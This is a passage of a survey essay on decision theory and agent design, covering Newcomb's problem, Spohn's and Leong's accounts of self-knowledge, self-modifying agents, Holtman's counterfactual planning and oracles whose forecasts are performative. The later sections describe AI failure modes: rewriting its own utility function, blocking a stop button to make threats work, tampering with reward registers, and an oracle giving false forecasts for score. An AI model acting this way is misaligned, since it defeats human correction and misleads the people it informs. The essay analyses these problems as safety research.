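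His other example is Death in Damascus. A traveler must spend the night in one of two cities, and Death, who is good at predicting people, is waiting in the city where he expects the traveler to go. The more the traveler leans toward either city, the more confident he becomes that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. Describing this back-and-forth requires the traveler's changing probabilities for his own act. Hájek cites work by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius that treats deliberation as this process, in which the agent keeps revising the probabilities of her acts until they settle. The example is also in some tension with Joyce's condition. A causal decision theorist's opinion about where Death is waiting depends on where he thinks he will go, so the probability of an act can indirectly affect its value.

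A ban on beliefs about one's own choice would also have to cover beliefs about more than one's own acts. Hájek notes that if an agent is sure her twin will choose as she does, any probability she gives to the twin's choice is also a probability for her own. She would have to give up both.

The same thing happens with the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The predictor's record shows how often people did what was predicted. To turn this into the probability of each prediction given each act, the agent needs a probability for the prediction itself. If the record is 99% for both predictions and she is 80% sure that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, she must be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 79.4% sure that she will take one box. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. That goes too far if the agent can start from the probability of the prediction given her act, as Rabinowicz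 allows. Even then, she has to be careful, because beliefs that seem to be only about the predictor's skill can give her a probability for her own act. Suppose she thinks that 99% of one-boxers were predicted to one-box and 99% of those predicted to one-box did so, and likewise for two-boxing. It follows from an equation Rabinowicz gives that her probability of one-boxing is exactly one half.

### Spohn's models of the agent's own decision

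Spohn's principle implies that no arrow in a causal graph may lead into the agent's act, because a model with no probabilities for the act can't represent what makes it more or less likely. Pearl's intervention enforces the same rule. In Newcomb's problem this seems to guarantee two-boxing, as it does for Carl. Spohn held this view from 1976 until a few years before his 2012 paper. In that paper he keeps the principle but changes the graph, and argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

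He introduces the change with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours, and she gets the money even if she never drinks it. By noon the scan is over, so she has no reason to drink. If she can foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink it.

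Spohn answers that she should decide before midnight, where deciding means settling the matter and refusing to reconsider it. Her decision then determines both the scanner's reading and whether she drinks. If she decides to drink, she gets $10,000 and feels bad for a few hours. If she decides not to, she gets nothing. So she decides to drink, and at noon she does so without reconsidering.

An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this because it contains her act but not her decision. Spohn therefore adds a node for the decision situation, the set of beliefs and desires that leads her to choose as she does. He calls a model with such a node reflexive. The node is an ordinary cause of the act and may have other effects too. He thinks such effects are familiar, since we often read people's intentions in their faces before they act.

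Ellery Eells had already put a decision node into his graph of Newcomb's problem, in which some earlier trait of the agent influences both her decision and the prediction. The agent knows what she believes and wants, so she learns nothing further about the trait or the prediction from her act, and she should take both boxes. Spohn's graph has no earlier trait, and the decision situation itself causes both the act and the prediction. If deciding to take one box makes the predictor fill box B, the agent should decide to take one box.

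Spohn insists that this is not evidential decision theory and compares two stories about smoking to show why. In the first, which is the lesion problem with a gene in place of the lesion, an agent may as well smoke. In the second, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking, so a rational agent should not want to smoke and therefore should not smoke. Smoking is a sign of cancer in both stories, but only in the second does the cancer result from the state of mind that leads to smoking.

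### What the reduction removes and what it keeps

The reflexive model gives the agent a full set of beliefs about herself. In particular, she is certain which decision situation she is in, and therefore which acts she won't perform. If she tried to compare her options with these beliefs, she would be in the same position as Eve with p equal to zero. Spohn has her choose with a smaller model, which comes from the reflexive one in four steps:

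1. Remove the node for the decision she is now making, along with every arrow into or out of it.
2. Wherever this node caused both the act and something else, draw an arrow from the act to the other thing, even if the other thing happened earlier.
3. Connect whatever influenced the decision to the decision's effects, except for the act, which must have no arrows leading into it.
4. Remove her certainty about her decision situation and every probability that follows from it, including the probability of her act.

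The smaller model keeps everything else, including her utilities, the other arrows, and any decisions she expects to make later. She may still have probabilities for her later acts, because later decision nodes in the model explain them. The reflexive model adds only her belief that she is in the situation the smaller model describes, and what follows from that belief.

In Newcomb's problem, removing the decision node puts an arrow from the act to the prediction, which Spohn calls a shadow arrow. It means that the two had a common cause that the smaller model leaves out, not that the act causes the earlier prediction. The agent now gets the same two values as Fiona and so takes one box.

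The argument depends mainly on the second step. When a common cause drops out of a graph, the usual rule is to draw an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one. In Newcomb's problem, that arrow would run from the prediction to the act. The ban on arrows into the act would then delete it, leaving Carl's graph, on which he takes both boxes. Spohn defends reversing the arrow by arguing that the timing of a decision's side effects should make no difference. If the predictor read the agent's mind an hour after she acted, the usual rule would draw the arrow from the act to the prediction and keep it. He sees no reason to discard the same information when the predictor reads her mind an hour before she acts.

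The fourth step matters just as much. If the agent imagined a different act while staying certain about her decision situation, the prediction would stay the same, and taking both boxes would earn her $1,000 more. She gets the one-boxing answer only by setting aside what she knows about her state of mind, a step similar to the erasure that Leong proposes. Spohn describes this step in words but gives no formula for the probabilities that remain.

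The smaller model also solves a problem about self-description. The decision node stands for the agent's view of her situation. If that view were the entire reflexive model, the model would have to contain itself. Spohn avoids this by letting the node stand for the smaller model, which does not contain the node. Yudkowsky and Soares deal with a similar problem by quining.

The agent therefore has a belief about her choice but sets it aside when deciding. Rabinowicz had considered a similar division, in which the part of the mind that forms beliefs can predict the choice but the part that chooses has no access to the prediction. He asked why the mind should hide the prediction if knowing it does no harm. For Newcomb's problem, Spohn can answer that the agent's certainty about her own state of mind would interfere with her comparison of the options.

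### Objections to Spohn's one-boxing

Spohn himself identifies what may be the weak part of his account. Someone might first hear about the boxes while standing in front of them, after the predictor has left. A decision made then can't have caused the prediction. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals the commitment. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which a person can hold without ever thinking about it.

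That is plausible for a simple belief about bears, but less so for an answer to a contrived puzzle that philosophers have argued about for decades. Spohn himself was once a committed two-boxer who thought he was being rational. The right graph also depends on what the predictor detects. If she responds to a trait that makes people likely to decide one way or the other, Eells's graph is correct, and Spohn agrees that under that graph the agent should take both boxes.

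Hájek's published criticism targets Spohn's 1977 claim that act probabilities play no role in decisions, but the 2012 paper still relies on that claim when it says that the smaller model contains everything relevant to the choice. Hájek objects that the theories of Skyrms and Arntzenius give act probabilities a central role. He adds that an agent can hold a belief that plays no role in its decisions, since probabilities mainly serve to express uncertainty.

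The second point no longer counts against Spohn, because his reflexive model lets the agent have these beliefs. The first is stronger, though Spohn could answer it in some cases. If Death predicts the traveler by detecting his decision, the smaller model has an arrow from the traveler's act to Death's location. Each city then carries the same 99% risk whichever way the traveler is leaning, so there is no back-and-forth for act probabilities to describe. But if Death relies on some earlier trait, the model has no such arrow, and the traveler's opinion about where Death is waiting can again change with his opinion about where he will go.

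Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn's paper among the forerunners of functional decision theory, and the two approaches give the same answer when a predictor reads the agent's decision. They seem to give different answers in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Neither twin's decision causes the other's, and whatever made them alike happened before either decided. Spohn's reduction adds an arrow only from an act to another effect of the same decision, so it would leave the twins' choices unconnected. Each twin would then defect, whereas functional decision theorists would cooperate.

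## Can logical counterfactuals be built by erasing what the agent knows about itself?

Spohn's agent knows her own state of mind but sets that knowledge aside in order to choose. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) proposes a similar step for any agent that knows too much about itself. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed function returned an output that it doesn't return. Leong argues that if an agent knows everything about itself and its environment, only one action is consistent with what it knows, so it has nothing to compare that action with. He proposes erasing information until several actions are consistent with what remains, then comparing them from that reduced state of knowledge.

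An agent can know little and still have only one action consistent with what it knows. If it knows that it maximizes utility, and no two of its options are tied, it can infer what it will do from the payoffs alone.

### Raw and decision counterfactuals

Leong distinguishes two ways of constructing a hypothetical. A raw counterfactual alters parts of a causal model of the world to get another model that is consistent throughout. A decision counterfactual changes only the agent's act at the moment of choice, as causal decision theory does. Suppose an agent in fact defects in a prisoner's dilemma. In the decision counterfactual where it cooperates, it is a defecting agent until the last moment, when it inexplicably cooperates. In the raw counterfactual, it was a cooperative agent all along.

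In the 2019 post, Leong holds that only raw counterfactuals describe what could have been, so any other kind must be justified as an approximation to them. (He later softened this and treated raw counterfactuals as one especially useful kind.) Decision counterfactuals are usually a good approximation and take much less work, since nobody has to figure out what history would have made the agent cooperative. They fail in Newcomb's problem because a different history would have changed the prediction, which determines what is in the box.

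Leong considers functional decision theory closer to the ideal because it changes the prediction too, but it still supposes something impossible. Leong would replace the agent's function f, both in the agent and in the predictor's model of the agent, with another function, f′, that actually returns "two boxes". This resembles Taylor's proposal to imagine the robot with a different program. Leong says that f′ should be similar to f in certain ways, but he doesn't say which.

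### Erasing the full box

Leong's main example is the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, with a predictor who never makes mistakes. An agent that sees the million knows four things:

1. Box A holds $1,000.
2. The predictor filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full.
3. The predictor never errs.
4. Box B is full.

From items 2, 3 and 4, the agent can infer that it will take only box B, so taking both boxes is inconsistent with what it knows.

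Leong first erases this conclusion about the agent's own choice. The agent could infer it again from the same three items, so Leong also erases item 4, and both actions become consistent. If the agent would take only box B on seeing it full, the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it would take both, the box is empty and it gets $1,000. The procedure therefore recommends taking one box, as functional decision theory does.

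Leong says the payoff depends only on whether the agent ends up taking one box or both. This is slightly wrong, since an agent that would take both boxes if it saw box B full, but only box B if it saw it empty, would find box B empty, take only that box, and get nothing. The recommendation stays the same, because no policy earns more than $1,000,000.

A less obvious problem is that an agent that takes both boxes can never face a full box B, so it is unclear what the predictor is predicting about it. Leong answers that the predictor predicts how the agent would respond to an input that represents a full box. A program can have a definite response to an input it will never receive.

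Erasure also changes whose payoff counts. It replaces a question about an agent looking at a million dollars with one about how the agent fares whatever it sees. Leong acknowledges adjusting the problem, but Carl, the causal decision theorist, would say that Leong is answering a different question.

Leong applies the same method to the choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero, so it takes the $10 without having to explore. The spurious proof can't arise, because it relied on the agent's source code, which the agent has forgotten.

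### What determines how much to erase?

In the transparent-box problem, Leong could have erased a different item. Erasing any one of items 2, 3 and 4, along with the conclusion about the agent's choice, makes both actions consistent:

| Item erased | Payoff for taking only box B | Payoff for taking both | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's rule for filling box B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Take both |
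| The predictor never errs | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Take both |
| Box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Take only box B |

In the first two rows, the agent still knows that box B is full, so taking both boxes adds $1,000. Two of the three erasures therefore give causal decision theory's answer.

A rule to erase as little as possible doesn't determine which of the three items to erase in the transparent-box problem. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* defines a minimal set of propositions to change as one that includes at least one step of every proof of the statement in question, and would no longer do so if any member were removed. Each of the three items meets this condition by itself.

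Leong returned to the example ten months later in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. He had come to doubt that the agent should forget what it sees, and suggested instead relaxing the assumption "the agent sees a full box" to "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates it seeing one". He admits that this is nearly the same as erasing the assumption, since the agent already knew the predictor was simulating it. But he thinks the new wording makes it easier to argue that the problem hasn't changed. He also says that what counts as the same problem is a matter of social convention.

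One commenter on that post wrote a short Haskell program to show that taking both boxes is a consistent outcome, because the predictor can show a simulated full box to a simulated agent. Leong replied that the program already builds in the relaxed assumption and that he was trying to justify this reading of the problem. The commenter agreed that they had no real dispute.

Convention won't help an agent with an unfamiliar problem, though it may be enough for a famous puzzle. The game in Leong's earlier post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* can be adapted to show this. Two players each choose A or B, and each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Someone tells the second player either that the first player will choose A or that both will make the same choice. The first player is the same in both cases, but the second player should treat the other's choice as fixed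 if she hears the first statement and as varying with her own if she hears the second. Leong concludes that counterfactuals depend on what the agent knows more than on the physical situation.

In this game, the second player should choose A whichever fact she hears. Now replace the payoffs with those of the twin prisoner's dilemma, and suppose that she hears both facts, that the other player will cooperate and that they will choose alike. Only cooperating is consistent with the two together. There are two ways to give her a real choice:

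- She erases the fact that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so she cooperates.
- She erases the fact that they will choose alike. Cooperating is still worth $1,000,000, but defecting is now worth $1,001,000, so she defects.

Each erasure removes her conclusion about her own choice and one other fact, and both erasures leave the same two actions open. She heard both of these other facts from the same source, and neither is more obviously part of the rules of the game. Choosing which one to erase is the old problem of deciding whether to draw an arrow between the two players' decisions.

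The procedure also gives an odd result when the predictor in the transparent-box problem is slightly fallible. Leong says that erasure isn't required when several actions are already consistent. If the predictor errs once in a million games, an agent that sees a full box may be a two-boxer she mispredicted, so both actions are consistent and erasure isn't required. With the full box held fixed, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. The recommendation therefore switches from one box to two when the error rate rises from zero to one in a million, much as Eve's choice jumped when her probability of taking one box reached zero. Leong could have the agent erase what it sees even when it doesn't have to, but he would then need a different reason to do so.

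An agent can also erase too much. In another of Leong's examples, the agent gets a further choice after the transparent boxes. If it took one box, it can have $1,000 or $2,000, and if it took both, it can have nothing or $10,000,000. An agent that has forgotten how it makes decisions doesn't know which offer it would accept, so it can't tell what taking one box or both is worth. Leong has it compare policies that cover all three choices, and the best is to take both boxes and then the $10,000,000.

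With a smaller prize, forgetting can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the prize is $1,500,000 instead of $10,000,000, and the agent considers itself equally likely to accept either offer. It then values taking both boxes at $1,000 + $750,000 = $751,000 and taking one at $1,000,000 + $1,500 = $1,001,500, so it takes one. If it remembered that it would accept the larger sum, it would value taking both at $1,501,000 and taking one at $1,002,000, so it would take both.

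Leong first suggests that an agent can safely forget its own program when the payoff depends only on what it does or what others predict it will do. He then considers problems where the payoff also depends on how long the program runs. He thinks these can still be fair if some program can quickly work out the payoffs and then either stop at once or wait, whichever gives the higher payoff. But the agent would have to remember its running time.

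### Does erasure presuppose counterfactuals?

Leong erases the fact that the box is full but keeps the predictor's accuracy, because he thinks the predictor would also have been right about an agent that takes both boxes. This is already a claim about what would have happened if the agent had been different, and the erasure was supposed to determine which such claims are true. His definition of raw counterfactuals is open to the same objection because it starts from a causal model, which already describes what would happen if some part of the world were changed.

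Leong later argued that this circularity is unavoidable. He asks why agents don't use crazy counterfactuals, such as that the world would explode if they published an essay. The obvious answer is that such agents would do badly, but to reach that conclusion we have to imagine how different agents would fare in various possible worlds, which requires already having a view about which worlds are possible. An agent that judges by its own set of possible worlds will usually conclude that agents who use the same set decide best.

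He offered a $1,000 prize for the best essay on the idea. The winner, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, argues that people invented counterfactuals but not causality. Organisms differ slightly in their DNA, and the real causal structure of the world affects which of them survive. Agents selected for achieving certain results would then come to reason causally, without anyone first deciding which worlds are possible.

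This is a plausible account of where causal reasoning comes from. It is less useful to an agent that has to decide what to erase, because the agent chooses only once and can't see how a thousand slightly different versions of itself would have fared.

In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, Leong accepts the circularity and discusses Casper's argument about a designer. He had found the question too vague in the abstract, and the argument gave him a concrete example to work on. But Casper's argument is about which program to install, so it doesn't tell an agent what to erase.

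### Who does the forgetting?

The longest exchange in the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* is about whether agents are supposed to erase anything themselves. One commenter objects that Leong treats erasure as a tool theorists use to turn a trivial problem into an interesting one. The agent still has to act, even if it knows enough to infer its own action.

The commenter gives the example of a predictor who cooks only what his guest will eat. A guest who dislikes pudding should be disposed to refuse it, because then he never serves it to her. So it can make sense to evaluate an action that contradicts what the agent knows, without erasing any of that knowledge.

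Leong replies that anyone who allows inconsistent actions needs a way to decide which ones to consider. In a fully described deterministic universe, the agent takes only one action, and nothing in the description separates other actions it could have taken from actions that were never possible. The commenter answers that the agent's program settles this by going through a fixed list of outputs. A robot has a clear set of possible movements even if it can predict which one it will make, but it lacks a way to work out the consequences of the movements it knows it won't make.

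The commenter seems to be right about agents whose programs contain such a list. Leong points out that some agents take shortcuts and never evaluate certain actions, and that an outside observer may want to criticize them for that.

The commenter also complains that forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly simplifies the problem. Leong replies that deontology and virtue ethics have many too, and that his proposal is at an early stage. He concedes that he exaggerated slightly when he claimed that a criterion for what to erase would solve logical counterfactuals "for free", since one would still have to explain why raw counterfactuals matter. But he thinks that is easier than explaining why anyone should care about inconsistent situations.

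In another comment, a reader asks whether the only way to find out what to erase is to analyze each problem by hand, from an outside perspective that the agent doesn't have. Leong answers that he would be pleased even if hand analysis were the best anyone could do, as long as it explained people's intuitions about these cases. He adds that he hasn't spent much time on how to determine what to erase.

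Leong's proposal is therefore, for now, a method for someone studying an agent. He describes the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten something. But programmers can already write the chicken rule into an agent, which nobody can yet do with erasure.

### Histories without self-modification records

Theorists can also leave facts about an agent out of their formulas without the agent forgetting anything. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, such an agent acts on the world and also chooses the policy that will select its next action. If a is what it does in the world, π is the policy it installs and e is what it then observes, its history is

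a₁ π₂ e₁ a₂ π₃ e₂ ...

Removing the records of self-modification leaves

a₁ e₁ a₂ e₂ ...

Everitt and his coauthors call a function modification-independent if it gives the same result for any two histories that are identical once the records are removed. They assume that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe are both modification-independent. They describe the assumption about beliefs as "mainly a technical assumption".

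The stripping is only notation. Nothing in the agent deletes the records, and the policy that selects its next action still takes the full history as input. The agent's evaluation of an action can also depend on the policy it would install, as a comparison of three kinds of agent shows:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. If it can rewrite that function, the best thing it can do is install one that gives every outcome the highest score.
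- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its current policy would stay in place. It is indifferent to rewriting itself and may install a policy that damages its own circuits.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will choose equally good actions by its original standard. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that would let it set its own utility permanently to 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic one wouldn't, because its future self would then stop trying to win.

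The ignorant agent goes wrong because its predictions leave out a fact about its own later choices, as in Leong's example with the further offers. An agent needs to know how it will choose later to evaluate what it does now.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same notation and show that the guarantee depends on perfect optimization. Their agent starts with a policy whose expected total utility is within ε of the best possible. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts it by a factor γ per step. By step t, self-modification can cost it, in expectation, up to

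min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

of the utility still to come. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is all the utility the agent could still get. The agent tolerates this because, discounted back to the first step, the loss is never more than ε.

Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is dualistic and modifies itself only through special actions. They add that for an embedded agent, it may be impossible even to define what counts as a self-modification. Someone therefore has to label the records before anyone can remove them, just as someone had to mark the predictor's copy of the agent in the program for Newcomb's problem.

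Modification-independence also rules out Newcomb's problem when the predictor reads the agent's policy. Suppose two agents have done the same things in the world, but one has just installed a policy of taking one box and the other a policy of taking both. If the predictor reads those policies before she fills the transparent box, the first agent sees a million dollars and the second sees an empty box. Their stripped histories are identical, so a modification-independent belief must give both agents the same chance of seeing the money.

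## How can a separate engine leave the agent out of its world model?

Nobody yet knows how to program an agent to forget the right facts about itself, but that may not matter if the part of the agent that plans never receives them. Koen Holtman (2021) designs several such agents in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical machine that is at least as good as people at solving problems in general.) In each design, an engine learns how the environment behaves, builds a world model from what it learns, and works out the best action in that model. The agent then takes the same action in the real world.

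### Two diagrams for one agent

Holtman specifies each agent with two diagrams. One shows the learning world, which the agent acts in and learns from. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability S(s′, s, a). The agent then adds s, a and s′ to o, its record of everything it has observed.

The agent doesn't know the function S, so a learning system 𝓛 estimates it from the record o. The resulting predictor, L = 𝓛(o), takes a state and an action and returns the probability of each possible next state. Holtman calls the learning system reasonable if L eventually approximates S well enough.

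The planning world is a model that the agent's computer builds afresh at every step. It starts in the current state and changes according to L, and a reward function R scores what happens. In the learning world, the agent's policy π produces each action. In the planning world, there is a free decision node where π would stand. The engine tries different policies π′ in that place and keeps the one with the highest expected reward:

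π\* = the π′ that maximizes E(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ...)

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ discounts later rewards. The definition of the agent then connects the two worlds:

π(o, s) = π\*(s), where L = 𝓛(o)

So the agent with record o in state s does whatever the best policy would do in the planning world. Holtman calls it the factual planning agent because its planning world is meant to be as accurate as possible.

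Even this planning world leaves the agent out. The real policy π consists of running the learning system, building a planning world and searching it for the best policy. None of this happens inside the planning world, where a policy is a rule from states to actions that the engine can change freely. The planning world therefore has a free variable in place of self-referential content. The agent with the two bills took the $5 because of what it had proved about its own program. Holtman's engine has no such program to reason about. It uses L to predict that one bill yields $5 and the other $10, and picks the $10.

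The planning world does misdescribe the agent in one way, by leaving out learning. Its record never grows, whereas the real agent will have a longer record at the next step and may abandon its plan. The engine therefore assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is information. Holtman handles this by adding random exploration separately.

### A self-model that the planner never uses

The record also contains information about the agent, because every entry shows what π did in some situation. Holtman points out that a second learning system, 𝓜, could use these entries to produce a model M that approximates π. M would be a learned version of the self-model P(a | s).

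He brings this up because people sometimes ask whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would develop self-knowledge, become confused about problems such as free will, and break down dangerously. He answers that none of his agents ever uses M to build a planning world. The agent could learn M and use it for something else, but its choice of action would stay the same.

Spohn's agent has to remove the belief about her own choice from her model before she compares her options. Holtman's engine builds its planning world from L, the current state and R, so there is nothing to remove unless facts about the agent are already in one of them.

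### Editing the planning world

With separate diagrams for learning and planning, a designer can also make the planning world wrong on purpose. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning and uses it to make agents indifferent to things they should leave alone. An agent is indifferent to some feature of its planning world if changing that feature would not change its expected reward. His recipe has four steps:

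1. Draw the learning world, including the agent's record of observations.
2. Draw a planning world that represents the agent's environment. Put decision nodes where the policy was, and add the rewards.
3. Find every path by which an action could affect the reward through the feature in question. Break these paths by deleting or rerouting arrows, or by deleting whole nodes.
4. Write a definition that makes the agent copy the best action from the edited planning world.

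Holtman's simplest example is an agent with a short time horizon. He introduces it before he states the recipe, but it fits the same steps. Suppose a designer wants the agent to ignore everything more than N steps away. The learning world already has a record, so step 1 is done. In step 2, the designer draws a planning world that continues indefinitely, with a reward at every step. In step 3, she deletes everything after step N. In step 4, she defines the agent as before, except that π\* now comes from the shortened planning world. The agent itself doesn't stop acting after N steps.

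For example, suppose the agent can make 10 paperclips per step by hand, or spend three steps building a machine that then makes 100 per step. If N is 5, building the machine yields 200 paperclips and working by hand yields 50, so the agent builds it. If N is 3, building yields nothing and working by hand yields 30. The planning world always ends three steps ahead, so this agent never starts building the machine, even if it runs for years.

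Holtman sees three advantages in this. People can supervise the agent more easily because it makes no long-term plans. Mistakes in the reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And in a conflict with people, the agent would have a weakness they could exploit.

A stop button works in a similar way. In the learning world, pressing the button makes the agent do nothing from then on. In the planning world, someone can still press it, but the decision nodes carry on as before, so the agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button. Holtman argues that expecting an intelligent agent to see that the button could keep it from earning rewards confuses the two worlds, since the rewards exist only in the planning world, where the button doesn't stop anything.

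The reply deals with the direct incentive but not with indirect ones. If the agent is rewarded for making paperclips, it may consider threatening people until they help. The planning world contains models of those people, and if the models are accurate, the modeled people will give in more readily when they can't reach the button. The agent may then block the button to make its threats work, even though it has no direct incentive to avoid being stopped. Holtman accepts that designers have to manage such incentives separately.

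Holtman's input terminal follows the recipe most closely. People use the terminal to send the agent improved reward functions while it runs. In an unedited planning world, the reward at each step depends on the function the terminal supplies at that step. The agent can make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives it 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step. It chooses the new function, much as the hedonistic agent rewrote its own utility function. He reroutes the arrows so that the current function scores every future step. Typing in another function then earns the agent nothing in the planning world. If people change the function in the real world, the agent uses the new one the next time it plans.

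This edit covers only the signal from the terminal. The terminal's metal and plastic are still in the planning world as part of the environment, so the agent might take the terminal apart for scrap to make paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap closer.

### How the agent gets back in

The agent's own computer is also part of the environment. The agent may observe the computer directly or read its design documents on the internet, and the learning system may then include the computer in the planning world. Holtman notes that his standard of reasonable learning doesn't prevent this. That standard requires accurate predictions, and an accurate model of the environment may well include the computer.

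Leaving the agent's reasoning out of the planning world can make the agent dangerous to itself. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to the computer's input registers, and the reward depends on the number that arrives there. An engine that models the registers will find that the agent could overwrite them instead of making paperclips. Its plans may also destroy the circuits between the input and output registers, because actions in the planning world come from the free decision node and continue without those circuits. The agent therefore expects to survive the loss of its own hardware, when in fact the computer would crash.

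Holtman's remedies change the rewards, not the model. He caps the reward per step, which limits the total to some amount B, and he subtracts a penalty when sensors detect anything entering a zone around the computer. If tampering has a 99% chance of going undetected and the penalty is 200B, the expected gain is at most

0.99 × B − 0.01 × 200B = −1.01B

so the agent leaves the computer alone. But this works only if the planning world represents the sensors and the zone accurately, and Holtman concedes that some risk remains.

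A less obvious problem is that L can fit the record perfectly while ignoring the action it receives as an argument. It can do this by storing a table of which state followed which. Suppose a room has a heater. If the heater is on, the room is warm at the next step, and if it is off, the room is cold. An agent takes over from an old thermostat that switched the heater on whenever the room was cold and off whenever it was warm. The agent's record starts with the thermostat's log.

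| State | Heater | Actual next state | Table's prediction | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | Warm | Warm | Yes |
| Cold | Off | Cold | Warm | No |
| Warm | On | Warm | Cold | No |
| Warm | Off | Cold | Cold | Yes |

The two-entry lookup table predicts warm after cold and cold after warm. It makes no errors on the log, and neither does the correct model, in which the next state depends only on the heater.

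Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is warm. With the correct model, it leaves the heater on. With the table, it expects the room to alternate between warm and cold whatever it does, so every policy looks equally good. If the agent breaks the tie by doing what the thermostat did, everything it observes will confirm the table.

The table depends on the thermostat's policy even though the thermostat doesn't appear in it, since cold is followed by warm only because something turns on the heater. L therefore contains a model of how the agent behaves, although nobody used M.

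Random exploration distinguishes the two predictors. Suppose the agent copies the thermostat in 90% of steps and chooses "on" or "off" with equal probability in the other 10%. In 5% of steps it will then do the opposite of what the thermostat would have done, and the table's prediction will be wrong. The probability that the table makes no wrong predictions is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, over 14 steps and below 1% over 90 steps.

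The learning system might try to make the table fit the exceptions by adding randomness, so that the room changes state with probability 95%. In 100 steps with five exceptions, this version gives the observed sequence of states a probability of 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 400 million. The correct model, which uses the actions, gives it a probability of 1.

Holtman also relies on Occam's razor, preferring the more compact of two predictors that fit the record equally well. This doesn't help much with the heater, because "the room changes state" is as short as the correct rule. But in a realistic environment, a table of every observed state would be enormous, so Occam's razor would strongly disfavor it.

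L can also ignore the action the engine supplies by including a working model of the agent's computer and predicting what happens next from that model's output. Holtman expects Occam's razor and exploration together to rule this out in most cases, but exploration does so only if the model can't predict the random actions. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a deterministic program, which a detailed enough model would reproduce. Occam's razor counts against a predictor that contains a model of a whole computer, but less so if L already needs that model for other reasons.

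### Predictions that change what they predict

An engine that only answers questions and leaves the decisions to people is usually called an oracle. An oracle can still have these problems, even though it has no actuators to misuse, because its answers are events in the world and can affect what it predicts.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is p, enough depositors react that the actual probability of a run becomes

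f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

If the oracle announces 20%, the probability rises to 30%. If it then announces 30%, the probability rises to 35%. A forecast p is still correct after people have read it only if p = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only solution, or fixed point, is 40%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewarding accuracy does not in general lead the oracle to announce 40%. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. One such rule gives a score of twice the probability that the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

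For a forecast of 40%, the squares add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The oracle scores 0.28 if there is a run and 0.68 if there isn't, so its expected score is

0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52

For a forecast of 0%, it scores −1 if there is a run and 1 if there isn't. The probability of a run is then 20%, so its expected score is

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.60

An oracle that maximizes its score therefore gives depositors a forecast of no risk when the risk is one in five. The false forecast calms them, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

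Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast maximizes the expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes) fails in some cases like this, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point. A designer can choose a rule that brings the highest-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as she likes if there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, but not if there are more than two outcomes.

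There can also be several fixed points. In their own version of the bank example, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. Under the scoring rule above, 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82. An oracle that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other, but the bank will probably survive if it announces 10% and fail if it announces 90%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that choosing between such answers is itself an act. An oracle that can choose has some control over the world, and training could teach it to use that control.

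### Predicting a world in which nobody reads the answer

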